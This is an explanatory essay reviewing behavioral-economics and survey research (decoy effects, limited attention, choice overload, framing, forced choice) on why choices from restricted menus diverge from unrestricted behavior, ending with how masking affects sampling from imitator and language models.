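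A restricted menu can also create a decoy effect that is absent from unrestricted behavior. Suppose a store sells two good beers and an inferior version of each, and a tester's menu includes both good beers but only one of the inferior ones. The good beer whose inferior version is on the menu will seem better than it does in the store. Menus chosen at random will often be lopsided in this way. Pair queries avoid the problem because a pair has no third option to act as a decoy and no middle option. But decoys and middle positions may still influence the unrestricted choices that the tester hopes to recover from the pairs.

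Cutting a range can turn a middle option into an extreme. Simonson offered people a choice of calculators in which more functions came with a higher chance of needing repair. When the calculators had 8, 16 and 24 functions, 48 percent of people chose the 16-function model and 47 percent chose the 24-function model. When they had 16, 24 and 32 functions, those shares were 26 and 45 percent. The change of menu shifted the log-odds between the two models by 0.57 nats, in favor of whichever was in the middle. A tester who pieced together the full range from overlapping menus would get contradictory odds for the options that two menus shared.

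Earlier menus can also affect later answers. Simonson and Tversky had people choose between gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or music, and one participant, picked at random, would receive a gift they had chosen. Half the participants first made three choices in which each extra coupon cost $5, and the other half made three in which it cost $15. Everyone then chose between gifts at a rate of $10 per coupon. The gift with more cash got 73 percent of choices from the first group and 47 percent from the second, a difference of 1.1 nats in log odds, although the earlier offers contained no information about what a coupon was worth. A person who works through a list of pair queries may therefore judge each pair by the ones before it, whereas a conditional-sampling oracle gives independent answers however many sets the tester tries.

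### Which actions have this structure

These effects seem most likely when people compare options side by side on attributes that come in amounts, and aren't sure how to trade one attribute against another. Choosing an insurance plan or a computer fits this description well, as do many decisions about how much to give or spend. A diner who leaves a tip, for example, trades generosity against cost. If a tester allows only tips of 20, 25 and 30 percent, 20 percent becomes the stingiest option, though it may feel generous in an ordinary restaurant. The diner may then choose the 25 percent tip more often than their unrestricted behavior, conditioned on those three options, would suggest.

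There is some anecdotal support from real markets. Simonson and Tversky describe how Williams-Sonoma, a kitchenware company, sold a bread maker for $275 and then added a larger one for $429. Few people bought the larger model, but sales of the cheaper one almost doubled. The company did not run this as an experiment, so advertising or growing interest in home baking could have contributed.

A decoy may not help its target even when the menu describes the options with numbers. Hasan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liu and Trueblood in which people chose between numerically described tasks that differed in difficulty and length. The decoys slightly reduced how often people chose the targets. People's preferences between chores may not follow the same pattern as their preferences between products.

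The decoy effect applies poorly to messages because their main differences, in what they say and how they sound, are qualitative. If a tester's menu includes a reply and a copy of it with a spelling mistake, the experiments with logos and signs suggest that the copy is more likely to reduce choices of the correct version than to increase them. Replies can also differ in degree, for instance from curt to effusive, and then a moderately warm reply may gain from being in the middle.

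Simonson and Tversky expect the menu to matter less when people have settled preferences. A shopper who buys the same brand of coffee every week has little reason to compare it with the brands next to it. Removing a few of those other brands should not change what the shopper buys, but if the usual brand is removed, the shopper has to compare the rest without a habit to rely on.

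## The number of options and limited attention

When a shop runs out of a customer's usual coffee, the customer may look at only some of the other brands before picking one, or may leave without buying any. The number of brands on the shelf affects what the customer notices and whether they buy at all. Shortening a menu can therefore change the odds of a person choosing one option over another, even if their ranking of the two stays the same.

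### A fixed ranking and a chance of noticing

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, model a person who always ranks the options in the same order but sometimes overlooks some of them. The options that the person notices on one occasion form the consideration set. Option x has a probability γ(x) of being in this set, which does not depend on the menu or on what else the person notices. The person takes the highest-ranked option in the set. If the set is empty, they fall back on a default, such as leaving the shop. They choose x when they notice it and overlook every option they like better, so

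P(x, S) = γ(x) × Π (1 − γ(y)),

where the product runs over the options y on menu S that rank above x.

Suppose someone prefers a to b and b to c, and notices a, b and c with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. The table gives their choice probabilities on four menus.

| Menu | a | b | c | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| b and c | – | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| a and c | 0.80 | – | 0.18 | 0.02 |
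| a and b | 0.80 | 0.10 | – | 0.10 |

Removing a makes b and c each five times as likely, so the odds of b to c stay at 1.1 to 1. Removing b doubles the probability of c but doesn't change the probability of a, because the person takes a whenever they notice it, whether or not b is there. The odds of a to c therefore fall from about 8.9 to about 4.4, a shift of 0.69 nats. Removing c leaves the odds of a to b at 8 to 1.

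Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in the working-paper version, give the general rule that the odds between two options stay the same if each excluded option ranks either above both or below both. So R_S = D_S if a tester removes only options that the person prefers to everything left on the menu.

This is true even if the person hardly ever chooses the remaining options. If they noticed a 99.9 percent of the time, they would choose b or c only about once in a thousand occasions, but the odds between the two would still be 1.1 to 1. Rarely chosen sets caused large errors when people's moods varied, because the mood that led someone to choose from the set also affected which option they chose. Here the person chooses b or c because they overlooked a, and in this model overlooking a doesn't affect whether they notice b.

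People's choices from a restricted menu might not match their unrestricted choices conditioned on that menu, because a distracted person tends to overlook several options at once. Suppose someone prefers a to b and b to c, and always notices c. On 90 percent of occasions they are alert, and notice a with probability 0.99 and b with probability 0.8. On the rest they are distracted, and the probabilities drop to 0.2 and 0.3. Most of their unrestricted choices of b or c happen when they are distracted, so b makes up only 35 percent of those choices. When a is not on the menu, they choose b 75 percent of the time.

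The tester also has to know the ranking. If the person in the table noticed a only 40 percent of the time, they would choose a more often than c from the full menu (0.40 to 0.27), but less often than c when those were the only two options (0.40 to 0.54). So the option chosen more often is not always the preferred one. In Manzini and Mariotti's model, the tester can instead find the ranking by removing options. Removing the higher-ranked of two options makes the other more likely to be chosen, while removing the lower-ranked one does not change how often the other is chosen.

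Once the tester knows the ranking, asking about pairs of neighboring options is enough to recover the full-menu odds. In the table, the odds are 8 to 1 for a against b and 1.1 to 1 for b against c. Their product is 8.9, which is the correct value for a against c on the full menu, while asking about a and c directly gives 4.4.

Limited attention can also reverse the effect of similar options. Suppose a traveler likes red and blue buses equally, prefers both to the train, and notices each of the three half the time. With all three running, the odds of choosing the blue bus over the train are 3 to 1. Without the red bus, they fall to 2 to 1, because the traveler has one chance to notice a bus instead of two. In Debreu's account, removing the red bus would raise these odds. Manzini and Mariotti point out that their model agrees with Debreu if the traveler likes the train best.

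### When attention depends on the menu

The chance of noticing an option probably depends on what else is on the menu. Manzini and Mariotti proved that if this dependence can take any form, any ranking of the options is compatible with any choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. A model that flexible therefore predicts nothing about R_S.

*A Random Attention Model* (Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues, 2017) adds one condition, monotonic attention, which requires that removing an option never makes a person less likely to consider exactly a given set of the remaining options. The condition holds if the person notices each option with a fixed probability, but it also holds for many other patterns of attention.

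In one of their examples, an online customer likes c best, then a, then b. The customer makes 85 percent of their searches on an engine that lists b first, then a, then c. This engine shows three products on a laptop (20 percent of all searches), two on a tablet (50 percent) and one on a phone (15 percent). For the other 15 percent, the customer uses a second engine and clicks only one link. This is the link for a, which also describes c, or the link for b if a is unavailable. The table shows what the customer buys.

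| Products available | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| a and b | 85% | 15% | – |
| a and c | 15% | – | 85% |
| b and c | – | 30% | 70% |

If attention were fixed, removing the customer's favorite, c, would not affect the odds between a and b. Here it raises a's share of the two from 77 to 85 percent, because whenever the customer would have bought c, they have also seen a and buy that instead. Removing b, the least liked product, has a much larger effect. On a tablet, b took one of the two places, and without it the customer sees c. Among choices of a or c, a's share falls from 59 to 15 percent, a shift of 2.1 nats in log odds. The customer also buys a less often overall once b is gone, which violates regularity, so changes in attention are one possible explanation of decoy effects.

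A tester who saw only these purchases could easily get the ranking wrong. Removing a leaves the odds of b to c at 30 to 70, just as a model with fixed attention would predict if a were the favorite. Cattaneo and colleagues show that logit attention, a popular model that applies Luce's formula to whole consideration sets, fits the purchases perfectly but ranks c last.

Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Overload*, instead assume that adding options never makes a person more likely to notice any particular one. They cite eye-tracking research in which people given more options looked at more of them, but at a smaller fraction. One explanation is that people look through options in a fixed order of prominence and stop after a certain number, so removing some options can only move the others earlier in that order.

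This kind of dilution makes people's choices from short menus more consistent than their ordinary behavior. In Manzini and Mariotti's formula, if a person notices every option with the same probability γ, the odds of choosing one option over the next in the ranking are 1/(1 − γ). Suppose γ is 0.2 when the person has many options and 0.9 when they have two. The odds are then 1.25 to 1 in ordinary behavior and 10 to 1 in a pair query, a shift of 2.1 nats in the log odds. An imitator that correctly copied the person's oversights would seem far too erratic compared with the person's answers to pair queries. An option that had never occurred to the person is the extreme case, because its γ is zero until the tester lists it.

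Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) tested several of these models in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, using 12,297 choices from 2,135 people online. The options were lotteries, and the experiment covered every possible menu of them, each with an inferior default. People had to solve a small task to understand each lottery, and the task came in three levels of difficulty. The data ruled out independent noticing with fixed probabilities, even allowing for differences in taste, when the tasks were easy or of medium difficulty, but not when they were hardest. Logit attention combined with differences in taste was compatible with the data at all three levels. Aguiar and colleagues estimate that limited attention may have led about 24 percent of people to make an inferior choice when the tasks were hardest, and about 4 percent when they were easiest.

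These results are discouraging for a tester who hopes to rely on fixed attention, because the model failed in the easier conditions, which are probably more like a short, clearly written menu.

### Choice overload

People can notice less without being any more likely to choose nothing. Cattaneo and colleagues compare two people facing two options. The first looks at both options half the time and at neither the other half. The second always looks at exactly one, picked at random. Both notice each option half the time, but the first often chooses nothing and the second never does.

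Choice overload means that people choose worse, or are less willing to choose, when they have more options. In the best-known study, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) ran a tasting booth in a grocery store, with 24 jams at some hours and 6 at others. Sixty percent of passing shoppers stopped at the larger display, compared with 40 percent at the smaller one. But only 3 percent of those who stopped at the larger display bought jam, compared with 30 percent at the smaller one. Of all passing shoppers, about 2 percent bought jam when 24 were on display and about 12 percent when 6 were.

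Later experiments gave mixed results. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of almost zero. The results varied considerably between studies, but Scheibehenne and colleagues could not identify any circumstances sufficient to produce overload.

*When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) analyzed 99 results from 53 papers and found a significant overall effect after accounting for four factors. Overload was more likely when the decision was difficult (because of time pressure, for instance), when the options were hard to compare, when people were unsure what they wanted, and when they weren't really intending to buy. The two analyses are compatible, since an average of zero can combine studies in which a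 larger selection discouraged people with others in which it helped them find something they liked.

Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, argue that most experiments would detect only the strongest overload. About 12 percent of shoppers bought one of the six jams, as we would expect if each jam independently appealed to about 2 percent of them. At that rate, about 40 percent should buy one when offered 24 jams. The usual test counts overload only if fewer than 12 percent buy, so it would miss overload that reduced buyers from 40 to 15 percent.

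They propose using choices from many small menus to work out how often people should choose nothing from the large one. Suppose 20 percent of people would take each of three products if it were offered alone, and 40 percent would take something from any two. Under random utility, the three products must then appeal to separate groups, so at least 60 percent should take something when all three are available. If only 50 percent did, that would be evidence of overload, even though more people took something from three products than from two.

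Dean and colleagues tried this with sums of money written out as arithmetic in words, so finding the best one took effort. Each menu offered one, two or all twelve of the sums, plus a default. On average, people took the default less often from the full menu than from the small ones, so the usual comparison would have suggested no overload, but the new tests found strong evidence of it. People also took the default from menus of two sums more often than random utility allows given their choices from menus of one, which suggests that even a very short menu can put people off choosing. Dean and colleagues deliberately chose a tiring task, so their experiment is better evidence that standard tests can miss overload than that overload is common.

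Adding options may also affect purchases differently as the menu grows. *The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems* (Long, Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with 1.6 million online shoppers that varied the number of recommended products. As the number rose, shoppers first became more likely to buy one of the products, then less likely. The UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the study suggests that people may delay or abandon a choice because they expect to regret it.

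Long descriptions might lead people to put off choosing, just as long menus might. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) proposes a model in which people put off choosing because they have too many attributes to attend to. If the model is right, people could be more likely to put off choosing between two insurance plans that differ in thirty ways than among ten brands of jam.

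Choice overload changes the odds among the chosen options when the people who give up would have chosen differently from the rest. If large menus made everyone equally likely to give up, whatever they would otherwise have chosen, the remaining choices would keep the same proportions.

### Closing the way out

In ordinary life people can usually do nothing or put off deciding, but a restricted query normally requires them to choose from the menu straight away.

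Suppose someone replies to 30 percent of the invitations they get by email and ignores the rest. They accept 80 percent of the invitations they answer. The invitations they ignore are mostly for events that don't interest them, and they would accept only 10 percent of these if they had to answer. If the tester removes only the option of not replying, they accept 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31 percent, of all invitations. This is 2.2 nats lower in log-odds than the 80 percent acceptance rate among their usual replies.

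The effect of removing the option to choose nothing depends on why people were choosing it. Manzini and Mariotti note that their formula also describes someone who notices every option but is "in the mood" for each only some of the time, and otherwise prefers the default of choosing nothing. When the default is available, we cannot tell this person from one who overlooks options by looking at their choices. If b and c each have γ = 0.05, both people choose nothing 90 percent of the time and choose b 51 percent of the rest. If the tester then requires them to pick b or c, the person who overlooked both can look again until they notice one, which leaves b's share at 51 percent. The person who was in the mood for neither might take b, the one they generally prefer, which would raise b's share to 95 percent.

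People also put off choosing when they find it hard to decide. Dhar (1997) found that they do this more when the options are close in attractiveness. In *Choice under Conflict* (1992), Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked people to imagine seeing a Sony CD player in a one-day sale for $99. Sixty-six percent said they would buy it and 34 percent said they would wait. When the sale also included a better Aiwa player for $169, only 27 percent chose the Sony, 27 percent chose the Aiwa, and 46 percent said they would wait.

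If we treat choices from the second menu as unrestricted behavior and let S contain the Sony and waiting, D_S gives the Sony 27/(27 + 46), or 37 percent. When S was the actual menu, 66 percent chose the Sony, a shift of 1.2 nats in log-odds. So letting people wait doesn't guarantee a conditional sample, because removing one of two attractive options makes waiting less appealing. These choices were hypothetical, and people might hesitate less or more with their own money.

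In *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003), Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson compared choices made with and without the option of choosing nothing. Allowing people to choose nothing weakened the compromise effect and reduced the relative share of options that were average on every attribute. Dhar and Simonson's explanation is that people who are unsure of their preferences take a safe option when they must choose, and take none when they can. Forcing a choice therefore favors middling options rather than splitting undecided people evenly. The decoy effect, by contrast, was stronger when people could decline to choose.

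Suppose that, of 100 people offered three cameras, 20 take the middle one, 40 take one of the other two and 40 put off choosing. The middle camera gets a third of the choices made. If everyone had to choose and 30 of the 40 undecided people took the middle camera, its share would rise to half, an increase of 0.69 nats in log-odds.

People who put off a decision often make it later. A tenant torn between two apartments may talk to a friend and sign a lease the next day, and a record of ordinary behavior that covers both days will include that choice. A tester who demands an immediate answer learns which apartment the tenant would have picked before talking to the friend.

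## Being shown the options and told of the restriction

People usually make decisions without first reading a list of options. Someone who gets an annoying email thinks of one or two replies and sends one. To restrict that choice, a tester has to describe the allowed replies, which removes most options and also shows the person the remaining ones in the tester's words. Luce's choice axiom is only about the removal of options. Survey researchers have long studied the effect of showing them by asking the same question in an open form, where people answer in their own words, and a closed form, where they pick from a list.

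### The issue that decided people's vote

Pew Research Center's *November 2008 Re-Interview Survey Final Topline* (2008) reports interviews with 1,500 voters after the US presidential election about the issue that had mattered most to their vote. Interviewers asked 744 of them an open question. The other 756 heard five issues in random order and said which one had mattered most, though interviewers also accepted an issue that wasn't on the list. Of the people who heard the list, 58 percent chose the economy, compared with 35 percent of those asked the open question.

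This 23-point gap is not yet evidence against the axiom. Only half of the unprompted answers were among the five listed issues, so the axiom predicts that each issue's share will double when people choose only among those five. The table rescales Pew Research Center's figures to exclude answers outside the list. The last column does the same for the national exit poll, which used the same list.

| Issue | Unprompted | Unprompted, rescaled | From the list | From the list, rescaled | Exit poll, rescaled |
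|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The economy | 35% | 70% | 58% | 64% | 64% |
| The war in Iraq | 5% | 10% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Terrorism | 6% | 12% | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| Health care | 4% | 8% | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| Energy policy | under 0.5% | under 1% | 6% | 7% | 7% |
| Anything else, or don't know | 50% | – | 10% | – | – |

The rescaled unprompted answers estimate D_S, and the rescaled answers from the list come close to R_S because nine in ten people kept to the list. Rescaling reduces the total variation distance between the two sets of answers from 0.40 to about 0.09. Before rescaling, the economy's share is 23 points higher among answers from the list than among unprompted answers. Afterwards it is 6 points lower, a difference that could be chance in samples of this size.

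A gap remains for energy policy. Fewer than four of the 744 people brought it up themselves, but about 45 of the 756 chose it from the list. The odds of someone giving energy rather than the economy as their answer rose from at most 1 in 70 to about 1 in 10, a shift of about 2 nats. The exit poll produced almost the same shares as the closed question, so this is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample. Two surveys with the same list can therefore agree closely and still both differ from what people say unprompted. Energy had been a prominent topic earlier in the campaign, and 22 percent of people made it their first or second choice from the list, so it apparently mattered to some voters without being the first thing they thought of.

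Some of the remaining difference may come from differences between voters. Pew Research Center's *High Marks for the Campaign, a High Bar for Obama* reports that the list raised the economy's share from 50 to 68 percent among Obama voters, and from 18 to 46 percent among McCain voters. Given the number of each in the sample, Obama voters were about three quarters of those who named the economy unprompted but less than two thirds of those who chose it from the list. Conditioning gives extra weight to people whose unprompted concerns were on the list, just as it did to the employee's hasty moments.

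### What people want in a job

The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found a larger mismatch in 1979, when they asked what people would most prefer in a job. Their list offered high income, no danger of being fired, short working hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. All but 1 percent of people who saw the list chose something from it. But when people answered in their own words, nearly 60 percent of answers fell outside those five categories, according to *Wiki surveys*.

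If the axiom held, the list would have multiplied all five shares by the same factor, about 2.3. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) shows that the factors differed widely. Income and job security had almost the same shares in both versions, while accomplishment rose from 21.3 to 59.1 percent, a factor of 2.8, and advancement rose from 1.8 to 17.2 percent, a factor of 9.6. The log-odds of advancement against income therefore shifted by about 2.3 nats.

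We can roughly rescale the open answers if we assume that income and security each had the same share in both versions. Accomplishment then gets about 50 percent, compared with 60 percent from the list, so most of its gap disappears. But income gets nearly 30 percent, more than twice its share from the list, although its two shares matched before rescaling. The total variation distance falls from about 0.55 to about 0.25, so the axiom leaves almost half of the original distance unexplained.

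Much of the growth in accomplishment's share could come from people choosing the listed option closest to their own answer. In the open version, 17.0 percent of people mentioned satisfaction or liking the job, and 15.4 percent mentioned pleasant or enjoyable work. Accomplishment is the closest option on the list, and if all those people had chosen it, its share would have been 54 percent. Advancement is harder to explain this way, because none of the common open answers resembles a promotion. Seeing it on the card may have reminded people that they wanted it. The way answers were coded could also have affected the results, since a coder has to decide whether "a job with a future" means advancement or security.

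Schuman and Presser then wrote a new list based on the open answers. It still covered only 58 percent of what people said unprompted, and the five categories common to both versions received different shares in each. The format also changed which groups appeared to differ. With the original list, men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement, but the open answers showed no such difference.

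### Listing options without forbidding any

Both comparisons list some answers and also change which answers are allowed. Schuman and Jacqueline Scott separated the two changes in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987). They asked one group an open question about the most important problem facing the country. A second group heard four problems that people rarely mention: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion and pollution. The interviewer told this group they could name a different problem if they preferred.

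In the open version, about 2 percent of people named one of the four problems. Among those who heard the list, 60 percent did, including 32 percent who chose public schools. Both groups could give any answer they liked, so the axiom predicts no difference between them. Limited attention is the obvious explanation, though people may also have taken the list as a sign of what sort of problem the interviewer had in mind.

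This experiment is the closest to a tester's use of rare sets, and it shows how hard the result is to check. Only about four of the roughly 170 people in the open group named any of the listed problems. Four answers are too few to estimate how D_S divides among the four problems, so we can't tell from these data how far the list changed the odds between, say, schools and pollution.

Survey researchers disagree about which format measures opinion better. In an experiment, Geer (1991), *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, found that open answers on balance reflect what people care about. Kalton and Schuman describe indirect evidence that a well-designed list sometimes classifies people more accurately. Either way, if an imitator is supposed to write what people write unprompted, it should be judged against their unprompted answers, even where a list would have brought out something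 they care about more.

If a tester collects both restricted and unrestricted answers from the same person, the order matters. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* warns that people are much more likely to mention an idea in answer to an open question if an earlier closed question has raised it. Making restricted choices first could therefore change the person's later unrestricted behavior.

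### One set, two descriptions

A tester can describe the same set of options in many ways. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In one group, 72 percent chose to save 200 people for certain rather than take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. A second group read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under the first program, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain option, a shift of 2.2 nats.

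The Many Labs project (2014) repeated this experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the effect again, at about half its original size. David Mandel argued the same year that many people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two descriptions don't mean quite the same thing. The effect vanished in Mandel's experiments when the text said "exactly 200". Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) found that it survived when they removed such ambiguities in other ways, so the explanation remains in dispute.

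Either explanation is a problem for a tester because D_S is a single distribution. If people choose differently under two descriptions of S, their choices can match D_S under at most one of them.

Describing an option more narrowly can also shift choices in the wrong direction. In January 2002, Pew asked half of a sample whether it was more important for President Bush to focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52 percent said domestic while 34 percent said foreign. For the other half, Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", and 33 percent said domestic policy while 52 percent said the war on terrorism. If people's answers were conditional samples, narrowing an option would never make them more likely to choose it. Here it shifted the log-odds by 0.88 nats in the narrower option's favor, though some people may have thought of terrorism as partly a domestic matter.

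The tester also has to choose whether to say what is allowed or what is forbidden. Suppose a person can answer an annoying email politely, ignore it, send a sarcastic reply or send an insulting one, and the tester wants to limit them to the last two. The tester could say "Send one of these two replies" or "You may not reply politely or ignore the message." Both instructions allow the same options, but the second mentions what the person would normally do and leaves them wondering why it is off limits. They might assume that they have already tried being polite and it didn't work, which would make the insult seem more reasonable.

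Survey experiments show that people respond differently to the language of prohibition. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), which covers Schuman and Presser's later book, describes a 1940 experiment in which 54 percent of Americans agreed that the country should "forbid" public speeches against democracy. When asked whether to "allow" them, 75 percent said no, a difference of 0.94 nats. Schuman and Presser found the effect again three times in the 1970s, and Bregje Holleman's experiments, published in 2000, found it in most but not all cases. These people were judging a ban rather than choosing under one, so the evidence for the email example is indirect.

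Eldar Shafir's *Choosing versus Rejecting* (1993) is closer to a pair query. People read about two parents in a custody dispute, one average in every respect and the other with both strong advantages and strong drawbacks. The second parent was chosen by 64 percent of people asked who should get custody and by 55 percent of those asked who should be denied it, even though denying custody to one parent means awarding it to the other. However, Many Labs 2 (2018) repeated the experiment in dozens of samples and found a small effect in the opposite direction. Testers may therefore get much the same answers whether they ask people to cross out one of two options or to pick one.

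Splitting a long menu into a series of short questions can distort the answers. Kalton and Schuman describe a telephone survey that measured family income with a series of yes-or-no questions. One version began by asking whether income was more than $5,000 and moved up until the person said no. Another began at $25,000 and moved down until the person said yes. In the first version 37.5 percent of families reported $15,000 or more, and in the second 63.7 percent did, a difference of 1.1 nats. Income is a matter of fact, so taste or mood should not explain the difference. Perhaps some people gave whichever answer ended the questions, or took the first figure as a hint about what was normal. A tester who estimates rare probabilities with a chain of conditional samples also relies on a series of short questions, and an early wrong answer would affect the final estimate.

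### Guessing what the menu is for

People in an experiment usually try to work out what it is about, and the menu is one of their best clues. John List tested this in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007). In the dictator game, one person decides how to divide money with a stranger. When people could only give money or keep it, 71 percent gave something. When they could also take a dollar from the stranger, 35 percent gave something, and when they could take up to five dollars, 10 percent did.

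Random utility can accommodate the first drop only if, on at least 36 percent of occasions, a person likes taking a dollar best, giving money second, and leaving things as they are least, which would be an odd ranking. More plausibly, the menu changes what each action means. When the only choices are to give or keep, the game seems to be a test of generosity and keeping everything looks selfish, but leaving the stranger's money alone looks decent when one could also take it. A tester who removed taking from the menu would therefore make people look far kinder than their unrestricted behavior does.

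Direct hints about the experimenter's hopes seem to have less effect. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) told participants in 11 standard tasks what the researchers expected them to do. They estimated that ordinary guesses about a study's purpose could move behavior within a range averaging 0.13 standard deviations, or about 6 percentage points for an evenly split yes-or-no choice. But most of those tasks have no obvious "right" answer. A menu of only two insults, or only two ways of cheating, makes it much easier to guess that the study is about bad behavior.

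People also adjust their answers toward what they think looks good. Kalton and Schuman report a small study of media habits in which some people signed a promise to answer accurately and received instructions and feedback on their answers. In this group, 38 percent said they had read the editorial page the day before, compared with 55 percent of people interviewed in the usual way. They also reported reading an average of 2.9 books in the past three months, compared with 5.3 in the usual interviews. In another study, about 48 percent of people who had been charged with drunk driving failed to report it under ordinary methods, and 35 percent still failed to report it when a random device hid from the interviewer which question they were answering.

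Many rare actions are embarrassing to admit. If every option on the menu is equally embarrassing, the embarrassment may not change the odds between them. Usually one option is less embarrassing than the rest, and people will choose it more often than their unrestricted behavior, conditioned on the menu, would predict.

### When every allowed action is bad

Unlike a conditional-sampling oracle, which always answers, a person can refuse. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Stanley Milgram told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. If they objected, the experimenter insisted, and eventually told them that they had no other choice. Of the 40 participants, 14 stopped anyway, so the restriction did not bind them. The other 26 continued to the highest level, which they would have been very unlikely to do on their own.

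When a question is merely difficult, people can often decline to answer it without distorting the other answers. Surveys that let people say they have no opinion provide some evidence. Effortmark describes a question about whether courts are too harsh or not harsh enough with criminals. Only 6.8 percent of people said they didn't know, but 29.0 percent did when the question offered not having enough information as an answer. According to Kalton and Schuman, first asking whether people have an opinion typically raises the share who say they have none by 20 to 25 percentage points. In most of Schuman and Presser's experiments, this did not significantly change how the remaining answers divided, as the axiom predicts.

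The axiom held less consistently with neutral answers. In one set of experiments, adding a middle position between two opposing views drew people from both sides without changing the odds between them. In two of three similar experiments by Kalton and colleagues, the odds changed.

Refusing a menu because everything on it is wrong is different, since the people who refuse are unlikely to be typical. This can even bring the answers closer to a conditional sample. For the employee with careful and hasty moments, the backup rate was 26 percent in recorded deletions and 83 percent in restricted choices. Suppose the employee may also answer "I wouldn't delete it", and does so on 95 percent of careful occasions and 50 percent of hasty ones. The share of backups among the remaining answers is then

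(0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53.

Refusals have removed many of the careful moments that rarely lead to a deletion. If the share of answers kept from each state were exactly proportional to how often that state leads to a deletion, the answers would match D_S. But people may also refuse out of embarrassment, which has the opposite effect. People who do send insulting emails have the most reason to say that they would never send either reply, and if they refuse, the remaining answers come from people who are only guessing.

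### Choices without consequences

A tester can't have people delete a company's files or insult a colleague to see how they would do it. Restricted choices among harmful actions will therefore nearly always be hypothetical, which is another way they differ from ordinary behavior.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, compared real choices with imagined ones. Participants stood before two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. A shock would go to the five mice unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the one. Of the people who believed the situation was real, 84 percent pressed the button, compared with 66 percent of people who only imagined it, a difference of 1.0 nat in log-odds. No mouse received a shock. Participants' answers to the usual hypothetical dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several did not predict whether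 they pressed the button.

People can also say they would act more kindly than they do. In *What We Say and What We Do*, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) studied choices between earning money and sparing another person from electric shocks. People were more willing to allow the shocks for real money than their hypothetical answers suggested. Describing the situation in more detail brought the hypothetical answers closer to what people did, so part of the difference may arise because a short description makes the situation hard to imagine.

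Hypothetical answers are also less reliable about money. In *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy and colleagues (2005) found a median ratio of 1.35 between what people say they would pay and what they do pay. Imagining a purchase is more likely to favor options whose drawbacks are easy to ignore than to raise the appeal of every option equally, which would leave the odds between two products unchanged. The employee can say they would make a backup without any effort, but making one at the end of a real working day might take another ten minutes.

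## How imitators behave when their options are restricted

An equivalence test needs conditional samples from both the person and the imitator. If M is the distribution of the imitator's unrestricted behavior, its conditional samples from a menu S have the distribution M_S(x) = M(x)/M(S) for x in S. A tester can change how a program computes its choice, which isn't possible with a person. Some ways of doing this give exactly M_S, but others give a different distribution, which is easy to miss because every answer is still on the menu.

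### Masking a single choice

Some imitators pick from a fixed list of actions in one step. The model computes a positive weight for each action, and the softmax function divides each weight by the total. In the earlier example of four actions with probabilities 0.90, 0.09, 0.008 and 0.002, the weights could be 90, 9, 0.8 and 0.2. To restrict the model to the last two actions, the tester masks the others by setting their weights to zero before the division. The total is now 1, so the probabilities of the last two become 0.8 and 0.2.

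Masking gives exactly M_S, because it leaves the remaining weights unchanged. It also takes no longer for a rare set than for a common one. A model restricted in this way satisfies Luce's choice axiom even if the people it learned from do not. Suppose a model learned from the employee who has careful and hasty moments. If a mask forced it to delete a file, it would make a backup 26 percent of the time, as in the employee's recorded deletions, rather than 83 percent, as the employee does when forced to delete one.

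### Masking text as the model writes it

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and apply the softmax function once per token. The usual way to restrict their output is to mask, at every step, any token that cannot lead to an allowed text.

Suppose a model answers invitations with two-word replies, and the tester allows only "Yes please" and "No thanks". The model starts with "Yes" 60 percent of the time and with "No" 40 percent. It continues with "please" 5 percent of the time after "Yes", and with "thanks" 90 percent of the time after "No".

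| Reply | Unrestricted probability | Conditional sample | Masking at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes please" | 0.6 × 0.05 = 3% | 8% | 60% |
| "No thanks" | 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% | 92% | 40% |

Both first words can lead to an allowed reply, so the mask permits both, and the model starts with "Yes" 60 percent of the time. It then has to write "please", however unlikely that word was without the mask. This shifts the log-odds between the two replies by 2.9 nats.

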